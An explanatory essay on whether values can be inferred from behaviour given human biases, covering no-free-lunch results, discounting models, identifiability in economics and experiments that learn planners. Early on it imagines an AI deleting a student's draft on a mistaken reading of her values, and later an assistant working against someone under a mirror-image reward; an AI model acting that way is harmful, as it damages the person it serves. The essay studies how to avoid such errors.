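# Can shared patterns of human error make a person's values identifiable from behaviour?

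## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a person values

Economists and computer scientists both use people's behaviour to infer what they want. An economist might use car sales to estimate how much buyers care about price, and then predict what they would buy under a different tax. A computer scientist might use recorded journeys to estimate what makes a route good, so that a navigation program can recommend better routes. Both must assume something about how people's wants lead to their actions. People forget things, misjudge odds and put off unpleasant jobs, so an observer who treats every mistake as a deliberate choice will infer wishes they do not have.

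*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects the work to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Most people recognise the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long a job will take, and conclude that the student wanted to submit on time. An observer who assumes that the student plans well has to conclude that the student preferred to lose sleep over the deadline and then miss it. Allowing for random errors is not enough to correct this, because they can run in either direction, so the student may have overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Another observer might assume hyperbolic discounting, which means giving immediate rewards far more weight than later ones, and infer that the student enjoys writing through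 the night. An AI system with that belief might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

All these observers watched the same month of work but disagree about the student's values because they assumed different theories of the student's errors.

### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, supply a vocabulary for stating the problem exactly. A *reward function*, R, is a numerical description of what a person values: it gives every action in every situation a score, here between −1 and 1. A *policy*, π, is the full list of what the person would do in every situation that could arise. The *planner*, p, is the process that turns a reward function into behaviour, including every bias and limit. The observer sees only the outcome:

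p(R) = π

Any pair (p, R) that satisfies this equation is a *decomposition* of the person's behaviour. No real observer knows the whole policy, but Armstrong and Mindermann assume that theirs does, because they want to know what stays uncertain even with complete data. A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it, given the observer's stated assumptions.

The usual way to find R is to assume p. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced this approach in 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning. It infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward function. The approach can work on a large scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved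 route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

A common choice of planner is the *Boltzmann-rational* one, which picks better options more often but not always:

P(a|s) = exp(β·Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s,a′))

Here Q(s,a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The higher the parameter β, the less often the person errs. If two options differ in value by one unit, a person with β = 1 takes the better one about 73 per cent of the time, and a person with β = 3 about 95 per cent. At β = 0, the person chooses at random.

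Even this formula leaves open what counts as a mistake. Rawat and Rust derive the same choice probabilities for a person who always takes the best option. In this econometric version, part of what makes an option best is visible only to the person, so the choices look random to an observer. Two researchers can therefore fit the same formula to the same choices and disagree about whether the person made any mistakes.

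In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) list the field's most common models of behaviour as perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and the closely related causal entropy maximisation. They consider all three too simple to describe people accurately. *Misspecification* is the gap between the planner a learner assumes and the one the person has.

Some ambiguity would survive even if everyone agreed on the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result for a planner of the Boltzmann type: behaviour fixes the reward function only up to a "potential". Take any function h that assigns a number to each situation, and change the rewards to

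R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ·E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the situation that follows and γ is the discount on the future. Whatever the change adds on entering a situation, it takes away again on leaving, so the person's behaviour stays the same. Researchers have a remedy for this: Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching the person in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics fixes the rewards up to a constant. Uncertainty about the planner is harder to deal with, because watching the person in more environments need not reduce it.

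### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

*Proof.* Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.
Then p(R) = π.

So the student's month is compatible with wanting to submit on time, with wanting to miss the deadline, and with caring only about the weather. Computer scientists call such results no-free-lunch theorems. Without assumptions, the data support no answer more than any other. Armstrong and Mindermann use related work by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show what this means in practice. Suppose an assistant has to act for a person without knowing the person's reward function R. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its result falls short of the best possible by at least half the largest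 shortfall that any policy could have under any reward function.

The planner in the proof produces a *degenerate decomposition*, which fits the behaviour perfectly but gives no accurate information about the person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three such decompositions.

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | The student wants nothing at all |
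| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 otherwise | The student wanted every step exactly as it happened, missed deadline included |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 otherwise | The student hated every step and took it for that reason |

Every decomposition, including the true one, also has a mirror image. Define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the pair (−p, −R) fits as well as (p, R) does. If the student wanted to submit and planned badly, the mirror image is a student who wanted to fail but planned, just as badly, as if to submit. If an assistant accepted the mirror image, it would work against the student as hard as it could. Shah and colleagues point out that pooling many tasks does not rule out the mirror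 image, because the same negated planner fits them all.

These planners are contrived, and it would be fair to suspect that the trouble comes only from contrived planners. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, finds the same trouble with a quite ordinary one. In Xing's model a person compares two items, and the log-odds of choosing the first are

default + attention × (difference in value)

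where the default covers such things as a habit of picking whatever comes first. Say a person chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time, which is log-odds of 1. Perhaps A is better by one unit and the person paid full attention (1 × 1). Perhaps A is better by four units and the person paid a quarter of the attention. Or B is better by one unit, and a default of 2 in A's favour outweighed it. Xing proves that for any values and any levels of attention there are defaults that reproduce the observed choices exactly. More comparisons of the same kind do not help.

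Looking inside a person may not settle what they value, even if we know their whole algorithm. Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, imagines an agent with two buttons and a third button, X, that only an outsider can press. The agent keeps pressing its first button, and each time the outsider presses X, it switches to its other button. That is its whole algorithm, but it leaves open what the agent values. The agent may value the first button, in which case X is something like coercive brain surgery. It may value the second, in which case X frees it from a constraint. Or X may change which button it enjoys.

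Evidence about the internal process behind a person's decisions can still help identify what they value. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. If her algorithm estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, she seems to want the money. If it estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are poor, she seems to want him to win. But this inference requires a further assumption about what the variables in Alice's head represent, which is difficult to check in a brain.

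### Does a preference for simplicity help?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, the standard scientific defence against silly ones, fails when inferring values from behaviour. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

The better-supported half of their argument is that the degenerate ways of decomposing a policy π into a planner p and a reward function R are within a small constant of the minimum complexity. A program that writes out p and R needs only one more instruction, "apply p to R", to produce π, so no decomposition can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate decompositions are hardly more complex than the policy, because, given π, a few lines of code define an indifferent planner that always returns π, or a reward function that gives 1 for doing what π does. The mirror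 image adds two minus signs. This assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the true pair has the shortest description. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not rule out the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy does.

The other half, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture, is that the true decomposition is much more complex than the minimum. They point to anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers influence people's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A true decomposition has to specify how strong the effect is, in whom, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, across cultures and within them, about what is irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. All of this seems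 to be information that the decomposition needs in addition to the policy.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, objected to this step. He argued that the complexity of the true decomposition proves little, because human behaviour is complex too. The true pair would have to be more complex than the shortest program for the policy, and it might be that program. Perhaps the shortest way to generate what a person does is to write down the person's values and biases and run them. In that case every degenerate pair contains the true pair plus a little extra code, and a search for the simplest decomposition would find the true pair first. He added that the same argument would rule out Occam's razor in physics, where one can always build degenerate combinations of laws and initial conditions from the record of events.

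Armstrong replied that the true pair must not only generate the policy but also specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. The degenerate pairs contain almost none of this information. He argued that unless some simple procedure can extract the facts about bias from the policy, a program that produces both the policy and those facts must be longer than one that produces the policy alone. Kokotajlo answered that this assumes what is in dispute. Armstrong conceded that such a procedure might exist, but took the long failure to find one as evidence against it. He thought physics was different because a physicist who could predict everything would have finished the job, whereas someone who could predict a person perfectly would still have to decide which of that person's actions were errors.

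Kokotajlo seems right that the conjecture remains unproved, but his hypothesis would help less than it appears to, even if true. A learner that weights decompositions by simplicity halves the weight for each extra bit of code. If the mirror image of the true decomposition is two bits longer, the learner favours the true one by only four to one, and Kokotajlo's hypothesis does not imply that the difference in length is large.

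Others have proposed adding a few obvious constraints instead. A reader of Armstrong's essay gave the example of a person who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich. The anti-rational reading implies that this person wanted to be stabbed, so the reader argued for excluding it, along with a great many others. Armstrong agreed that this works against any particular absurdity, but he expected so many near-absurdities to remain that anyone who added enough constraints to exclude them would in effect have written the reward function by hand. The reader was not persuaded, and the exchange leaves open how much one broad, easily specified constraint can rule out. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that methods which use only behaviour have to rely on strong assumptions.

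### Why better prediction is not enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion by considering how the inferred values would be used. His "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation to what a human wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that human would do after any sequence of observations. He considers even this version far from solved.

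Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person yields a perfect imitation of that person, even though in most of machine learning a more accurate model is a better one. An imitation of the student will start the paper a month early and miss the deadline. To do better on the student's behalf, an assistant has to keep working on the paper but discard the two-week estimate. The model of error determines what to keep and what to discard, so Christiano calls it "the main affair". Accuracy can't guide this choice, because all decompositions of the same policy into values and errors predict behaviour equally well. Steinhardt and Evans make the general point that machine learning is good at matching the signals it observes but less useful for inferring unobserved variables, such as preferences.

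Christiano accepts that crude error models work well enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, and the Google Maps result is consistent with this. He doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that biology solves the problem, since a principled answer to what the human brain optimises would probably be reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by a person's values.

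### What the population would have to supply

Written as a probability, the gap is easy to see. To learn about R from a policy, an observer needs the likelihood

P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R,p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this quantity is undefined without P(p), a probability for each way in which a person might turn values into behaviour. The proposal is to take P(p) from the population. People misjudge deadlines, discount the future and lose track of long plans in broadly similar ways, and psychologists have studied these patterns for decades. A *population prior* gives high probability to planners with the familiar faults and next to none to the indifferent planner or the backwards one. With it in hand, an observer can apply Bayes' rule to a new person and expect most of the degenerate decompositions to drop out.

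Armstrong suggests something close to this in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, where he restates the problem as a shortage of information. Biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, so the rest must come from elsewhere. An AI system that already understood human concepts might get it if told to read a collection of psychology research and "take it as roughly true". When a reader asked whether this would yield the right assumptions, Armstrong said no, but that it would come much closer than other approaches.

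The theorem applies to psychologists too. They can count how often people miss deadlines, but to count how often people *misjudge* deadlines, they must already have assumed that those people wanted to meet them. A population that did not care about deadlines would produce the same data as one that misjudged them. Armstrong and Mindermann use *normative assumption* to mean a belief about what counts as an error or a value, where observing behaviour cannot supply that belief. They think that people make such assumptions all the time, and share them, which is why almost everybody agrees about the student. A population prior therefore has normative assumptions built into it, and its merit would be that they are widely held.

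It also matters what becomes of the prior as observations accumulate. Suppose that an observer has narrowed the student down to two decompositions:

- the student wants to submit on time and underestimates the work;
- the student estimates well and likes working under a deadline that has become hopeless.

Suppose also that the two predict the same behaviour in every situation, and that the population prior favours the underestimating student by 4 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to what the observer sees. That ratio is 1 for every observation, so the odds are still 4 to 1 after a thousand missed deadlines. If the hypotheses instead predicted different behaviour, and each observation were twice as likely under the one that began at 4 to 1 against, the odds would be 256 to 1 in its favour after ten observations, and the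 prior would matter little.

The econometricians Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, split a prior into a part that data can revise and a part that they call unrevisable. Here, data can revise beliefs about the policy but not beliefs about which decomposition lies behind a given policy, because the likelihood is the same for every decomposition that fits. Giacomini and Kitagawa recommend that researchers report the range of conclusions obtainable under every possible choice of the unrevisable part. If all planners are allowed, the probability that the student wanted to submit on time could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Any narrower conclusion, including the 80 per cent implied by odds of 4 to 1, comes entirely from restricting the planners.

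An 80 per cent probability may be accurate for students in general. If four in five of those who behave this way are poor forecasters, a learner that treats them all as poor forecasters will stay wrong about one in five, however much of their behaviour it observes. How bad that is depends on the standard. The *average-case standard* judges a value learner by its mean error over people. The *worst-case standard* judges it by its error for the person it serves worst, who may well be an *atypical person*, someone whose planner has little or no probability under the population prior.

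## Procrastination and temptation: writing known biases into the model

One way to build a population prior is to take a few errors that psychologists have described, write each as a formula, and let the observer consider only planners that make those errors. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for plans that people make and later abandon. They mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who allows only for random error might predict this person's smoking very well and still conclude that the person values it.

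### Hyperbolic discounting

The formula for abandoned plans is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward at delay d the weight

1 / (1 + k·d)

where k sets how steeply the person discounts. Take k = 1 and measure the delay in days. Then $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are a month further off, $100 after 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 after 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, the person takes the $100 after all. Economists call this a *preference reversal*. Exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by the same factor γ for every day of delay, never produces one. Someone who prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow must have a γ below 0.91, and with that γ they would also choose the $100 a month in advance.

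To predict a whole sequence of actions, the observer also needs to know what people expect of their own future choices. A *naive* planner assumes that its later self will weigh the options as it does now. A *sophisticated* planner predicts its later choices correctly, including the ones it would rather not make. Evans and colleagues write the expected utility of taking action a in situation s, at delay d, as

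EU(s, a, d) = U(s,a) / (1 + k·d) + E[EU(s′, a′, d+1)]

where s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The naive planner predicts a′ as though it would choose at delay d+1, from a distance. The sophisticated planner predicts a′ at delay 0, which is how it will really choose when the time comes. Both pick actions by the Boltzmann rule, so they also make random errors. False beliefs enter as probabilities, such as a 90 per cent confidence that a restaurant is open, which the person updates by Bayes' rule on seeing the door.

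The observer then jointly infers the person's utilities, beliefs, k, level of random error, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. Evans and colleagues gave each of these a uniform prior over a bounded range. They did not measure how common naive planners are, so their prior uses knowledge of the population only to list the possible errors.

### One walk, several preferences

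The main example is a walk to lunch. Alice's town has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to her starting point, and D2 is beside the shortest route to the café. Alice sets off along that route but stops at D2 and eats a doughnut. She should have gone to D1 if she wanted a doughnut, or kept walking if she wanted to eat at the café.

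Some invented numbers show how a naive planner gets there. Suppose that a doughnut is worth 6 to Alice and lunch at the café 12, that k = 1 per step, and that each place pays off on arrival. (Evans and colleagues also let a meal have a delayed payoff, one step later.)

| Option | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value at the door of D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café, short route | 8 | 12/9 = 1.33 | 12/3 = 4 |
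| Café, long route avoiding D2 | 10 | 12/11 = 1.09 | – |
| Doughnut at D1 | 5 | 6/6 = 1 | – |
| Doughnut at D2 | 6 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 6/1 = 6 |

At the start, the café by the short route looks best, so Alice goes that way. At the door of D2 she is two steps from the café, but the doughnut is now worth 6 and the café only 4. Beth has the same tastes and k, but she is sophisticated. She knows the short route would end in a doughnut at D2, which is worth only 0.86 to her at the start, so she takes the long route and reaches the café.

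If the observer assumes that Alice is naive with k = 1, her walk implies that the café is worth between 9 and 18 to her. Below 9, she would have gone straight to D1, and above 18, she would have walked past D2. If she makes no random errors, the walk also rules out any k below 0.1, because no value for the café would then produce this route.

The same walk is consistent with other preferences if we assume a different planner. Alice may like doughnuts best and not have known that D1 was open, or she may think D2 makes better doughnuts. She may also make so many random errors that we can learn almost nothing from one lunch. Beth's detour is just as ambiguous. She may have wanted noodles, not known that the noodle shop on her way was closed, and settled for the café.

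### Comparison with human judges

Evans and colleagues tested whether people's explanations of these walks match their model's inferences. In one experiment, 120 participants saw two earlier lunches that suggested the walker preferred the café, followed by either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information about the town. Participants rated four explanations from 1 to 3, and the highest-rated were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. They found it less plausible that the walker wanted variety or liked long walks.

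In another experiment, participants received no background information and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice and 40 for Beth. People and the model agreed on the three leading explanations for each walk, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. Judging by the numbers above, this is probably because temptation explains Alice's walk only if the café's value falls within a limited range, and Bayes' rule gives a lower probability to an explanation that needs such a coincidence.

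In the last experiment, 50 participants judged which place someone preferred after the person had eaten two lunches at the doughnut shop and one at the café, reached by Beth's route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of participants chose it. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. The responses are good evidence that people do more than count meals, but weak evidence that most would infer a preference for the café, since 27 out of 50 is close to an even split.

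All three experiments compare the model with what other people would infer about the walker. They can show that the model's assumptions about error are common, but not that those assumptions are right about any particular person. Evans and colleagues say that finding a different standard is a priority.

### Why the bias leaves a signature

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof required a planner that could produce any behaviour. The planners here have very few settings, mainly k and whether the agent is naive or sophisticated, so most combinations of planner and utilities don't fit even a few lunch choices.

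Preference reversals provide much of the evidence of bias. Suppose that Alice discounts exponentially, by a factor of γ per step, and let V be the value of the café. If she sets out for the café rather than for D2, V·γ² must be greater than the value of a doughnut, because the café is two steps further away, but if she then stops at D2, V·γ² must be less. No γ and fixed pair of values can satisfy both conditions, so the observer has to suppose a bias, a false belief or a random error. If the pattern repeats over several lunches, random error becomes steadily less likely.

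This argument assumes that Alice's values are fixed and that only the meals matter to her. She may have become hungrier on the way, or she may enjoy walking along that street. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, make the same point about an example from the economist Richard Thaler. Many people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefer two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year. An economist can explain this without assuming any bias by letting the value of an apple change over time. A reversal is therefore evidence of bias only if the observer has already restricted what the person might value.

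### What it takes to identify the discounting

Economists have worked out which restrictions are enough. They often use a simplified formula in which the present has weight 1 and a reward t periods away has weight b·δ^t. Here δ measures ordinary patience, and b, which is below 1 for a present-biased person, marks down everything that is not immediate. (Economists usually call it β, but it has nothing to do with the β of the Boltzmann-rational planner.)

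Abbring and colleagues first show that, for sophisticated planners, any values of b and δ can reproduce the observed choices exactly when paired with suitable utilities. Reducing the unknown planner to these two numbers is therefore not enough to identify it from behaviour.

The usual remedy is an *exclusion restriction*. The economist finds two situations in which an option has the same payoff now but leads to different futures. If people choose differently in the two situations, the difference has to come from how much they care about the future. In an example from Abbring and colleagues, the price of a rival brand of margarine does not change what a shopper gets from the tub they are buying. But today's prices help to predict later prices, which matter to shoppers who know they tend to stick with the brand they last bought.

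Abbring and Daljord (2018) showed in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that one such restriction may leave several possible discount factors, even for exponential discounting. Separating b from δ requires at least two restrictions and three periods of choices. With only two periods, choices reveal only the product b·δ, the weight the person puts on the next period relative to the present. A third period adds a trade-off between two future dates, which depends on δ alone.

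In practice, b and δ are hard to estimate separately. Abbring and colleagues simulated a million people choosing over three periods, with b = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, and estimated both numbers from 100 data sets. The estimates of the product were close to the true 0.4, but the separate estimates of b and δ varied widely along the curve b·δ = 0.4. Fitting an exponential model to such data gave a precise discount factor of 0.40. A researcher who ignored present bias would therefore see nothing wrong, and would conclude that these people cared less about the distant future than they do.

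Experts have also been wrong about what the data can show. In a 2015 study of women's decisions about mammograms, Hanming Fang and Yang Wang claimed that exclusion restrictions identify a model of this kind for almost all data sets. Many later papers cited the claim. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that the theorem behind it doesn't establish identification for any data set that the model could generate, because all of them fall among the exceptions. However, Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, proves that for a sophisticated person with a finite horizon, changes in choice probabilities over time uniquely determine b, δ and the utilities.

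Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for commitment instead. People who lock away their savings for no immediate benefit seem to expect a reversal and to want to prevent it. Beth's detour is this kind of commitment.

### Knowing the bias may still not reveal the values

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that an observer who knows exactly how a person discounts future rewards, and has unlimited data on their behaviour, may still be too uncertain about the person's values to say what they should do without the bias.

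In their example, a person can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). Before buying or before exercising, the person can go home instead (0). A reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + t). At the start, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which beats going home. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A naive person buys the membership and never uses it. A sophisticated person foresees this and goes home at once, just as someone with no interest in fitness would. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

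A different set of rewards, constructed here for illustration, gives the same behaviour for all three.

| | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy | Go home at the start | Go home after buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered rewards | 14 | −46 | 30 | 0 | −30 |

With the altered rewards, the full plan is still worth 14 − 46/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, and after buying, exercising is still worth 1 less than going home. Boltzmann random errors would also be as common as with the original rewards. But suppose an assistant advises the person to act as an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 would. It recommends buying and exercising under the original rewards, where the plan is worth 8.9, but staying away from the gym under the altered rewards, where the plan is worth −3.1.

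Skalse and Abate show that this problem arises in nearly every environment with a bounded horizon whenever the person's discounting over the first step differs from the discounting used for the advice. Only the person's own discounting cancels the alteration. This counts against the plan of inferring values from biased behaviour and then removing the bias.

An observer could rule out the altered rewards by assuming that going home is worth 0 in every situation. Rawat and Rust call an option with a known reward an anchor action. They explain that if the observer also knows the discount factor and the person's beliefs, one anchor action in each situation is enough to identify all the other rewards. They call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor produces wrong rewards while the model still fits the behaviour perfectly.

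### When errors reveal more than good choices do

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that biases can also make values easier to infer, if the observer models them correctly. They simulated people with eight kinds of departure from rational planning, including short horizons, optimism, loss aversion and hyperbolic discounting. In small random environments, every kind except loss aversion had some setting at which an observer with the correct model and enough data learned more from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

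The reason is that rational people with different values often do the same thing. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver who wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars while keeping up speed. They gave the driver one of four reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the cars under all four. A myopic driver who planned only three steps ahead also merged when speed mattered little, but left the road to overtake the car in front when speed mattered a lot. The long-sighted driver's behaviour gave the observer almost no information about the reward function (0.004, where full identification would be 1.39). The myopic driver's behaviour gave 0.696, about as much as narrowing the four candidates to two.

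Random errors can be informative in the same way. Suppose one option is worth some positive amount θ and the other is worth nothing. A rational person always takes the first, whatever θ is. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it more often the larger θ is, so the frequency of mistakes reveals how much the person cares. But the observer has to know β, because a person with β = 1 and θ = 3 errs as often as one with β = 3 and θ = 1.

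The advantage disappears when the observer uses the wrong model. Chan and colleagues had an observer treat people with systematic biases as Boltzmann-rational, and the inferences were sometimes worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. In one case, a simulated person on a small grid walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The observer assumes that the person saw both and concludes that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much. The choice of model mattered far more than whether the person was rational. An observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, as did one that confused a short planning horizon with steep discounting. Theorists have tried to establish formal bounds on how far this tolerance extends in general.

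All the people in this study were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that scoring inferences about real people requires knowing what those people value, and that finding this out requires assumptions about their biases.

### Someone has to choose the list

The observer in these studies can recognise only the biases that researchers included. Suppose Beth takes the long route because a dog on the short one frightens her. Evans and colleagues' model does not include the dog, so the observer would have to attribute the detour to temptation, a mistaken belief about the noodle shop or random error. As Beth repeated the detour, random error would become less plausible, and the observer could assign a high probability to the explanation that she was resisting doughnuts. Including more biases helps, and learning the planner from data might too, but no amount of observation can raise the probability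 of a planner whose prior probability is zero.

Researchers also have to decide that the items on the list are errors. Chan and colleagues model loss aversion by passing each reward r through a function f that exaggerates losses relative to gains. They note that a rational person whose rewards were f(r) would behave the same way. No observation of a person's choices could therefore settle whether they overreact to losses or really do mind them more.

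The same is true of Alice. Evans and colleagues treat her undiscounted utilities as her preferences, which makes the café her real choice and the doughnut a lapse. Most people would probably agree, as they would about the smoker who wants to quit. But Alice preferred the café when she set out and the doughnut when she reached D2, and Skalse and Abate point out that when preferences change like this, it becomes ambiguous whether one policy is better than another. An assistant that steers her past D2 acts on her earlier preference because its designers decided, before observing her behaviour, that this preference should take priority.

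## Learning one planner from many tasks

A list of human biases would not include Beth's fear of one particular dog. Shah and colleagues tried to do without a list. They trained a neural network to plan as a person does, with whatever errors that person makes, and then searched for the reward function that would make the network behave as the person did.

### What the learner has to assume

In this setting a planner receives a description of the environment, w, as well as a reward function:

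p(w, R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies if the planner can be any function, so Shah and colleagues combine Assumption 1 below with either 2a or 2b.

- Assumption 1: the person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments.
- Assumption 2a: the person is close to optimal.
- Assumption 2b: the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, Rohin Shah said he could not state Assumption 1 formally, because a planner that follows one rule in one environment and an unrelated rule in another is still technically a single planner. The code implements the assumption by using one network for every task. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, so this favours simple planners.

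Armstrong and Mindermann argued that simplicity does not help, but they measured the complexity of the planner and the reward function together. Shah and colleagues penalise complexity only in the planner. A planner that ignores rewards would have to store a separate policy for each of thousands of environments, which the penalty discourages. This approach assumes that people plan in the same way in every environment. Shah and colleagues call the assumption strong, since people probably have different rules of thumb, and so different biases, for different kinds of task.

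Assumption 1 does not exclude the mirror image, so the learner also needs 2a or 2b.

### Two ways to train the planner

The planner is a *value iteration network*. Value iteration is an algorithm for finding the best route across a map. It repeatedly updates each square's value to that square's reward plus the discounted value of the best square within reach. The network performs the same kind of updates but learns from data where each move leads, so it can represent someone with mistaken beliefs about the world. Researchers can adjust either the network's weights or its input rewards by gradient descent, which makes many small changes that each reduce the mismatch between predicted and observed actions.

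If the observer knows some of the rewards, the procedure has two steps:

1. Hold the known rewards fixed, and adjust the planner until it reproduces the person's behaviour in those tasks.
2. Hold the planner fixed, and adjust the rewards in the remaining tasks until the planner reproduces the behaviour there.

An observer who knows no rewards, and assumes instead that the person is close to optimal, needs four:

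1. Generate random environments and rewards, and compute what an optimal agent would do.
2. Train the planner to imitate that agent.
3. Hold this planner fixed, and make a first estimate of the person's rewards.
4. Starting from that planner and those rewards, adjust both together until they reproduce the person's behaviour.

The assumption of near-optimality affects only the starting point. Step 4 does not penalise the planner for moving away from optimal planning, so how close it stays depends on things like how long training lasts and how large each adjustment is. Filan suggested adding an explicit penalty, and Shah agreed that this would be easier to control.

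### Simulated people in a grid

Shah and colleagues tested both procedures on random 14×14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried a reward, which could be negative. Moves sometimes slipped sideways. They simulated twelve people. One planned optimally, two discounted hyperbolically (one naive, one sophisticated), one had a short planning horizon, one was overconfident that moves would go as intended, and one was underconfident. The other six were copies of these who also made Boltzmann random errors.

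The learner received 8,000 demonstrations for each simulated person. In the version with known rewards, 7,000 of them included the rewards, and the learner had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent instead of the person, and used the trained network as the assumed planner.

The researchers scored the inferred rewards by having an optimal planner pursue them and measuring how much true reward it collected, as a percentage of the maximum. Shah told Filan that positive and negative rewards were roughly symmetric, so an arbitrary guess would score about zero. He also said that a good score depended mostly on finding the single best square. A learner could therefore score well and still be wrong about much of what the person valued.

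The table gives the published mean for each method, followed by figures calculated from the scores for individual simulated people. All are percentages.

| What the learner did | Mean reward | Reward, six people without random errors | Reward, six people with random errors | Reward, worst-served person | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the planner from known rewards | 89.5 | 87 | 92 | 79 | 60 |
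| Started near optimal, trained planner and rewards together | 86.4 | 87 | 86 | 76 | 61 |
| Started near optimal, alternated between the two | 85.0 | 84 | 86 | 80 | 61 |
| Assumed a Boltzmann-rational person | 79.7 | 75 | 85 | 71 | 59 |
| Assumed an optimal person | 67.0 | 87 | 47 | 7 | 59 |
| No near-optimal start, trained together | 2.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 69 |
| No near-optimal start, alternated | −3.9 | −4 | −4 | −9 | 61 |

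For all twelve people, the learner that trained planner and rewards together without starting from a near-optimal planner predicted behaviour best. The test used new grids with the same rewards but different walls, so the learner had not just memorised routes. Yet the rewards it inferred were about as good as guesses. Joint training only requires the rewards to contain the information used by the planner, and they can encode it in any form the planner has learned to decode. Reading them directly as a list of desirable squares therefore picks out the wrong squares.

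The two learners that alternated show the same thing more clearly. Both predicted 61 per cent of actions, but one scored 85.0 on values and the other −3.9. Christiano had argued that accurate prediction isn't enough to choose between decompositions, and here the starting point alone determined which one each learner reached.

### How much of the bias did it learn?

The averages overstate how well the learned planners handled bias. For the six people without random errors, five of whom had a systematic bias, the learner that started near optimal did no better than one that assumed the person was optimal. Its whole advantage came from the people who made random errors. It had learned that people make random errors, but the scores show little sign that it had learned to correct for their biases.

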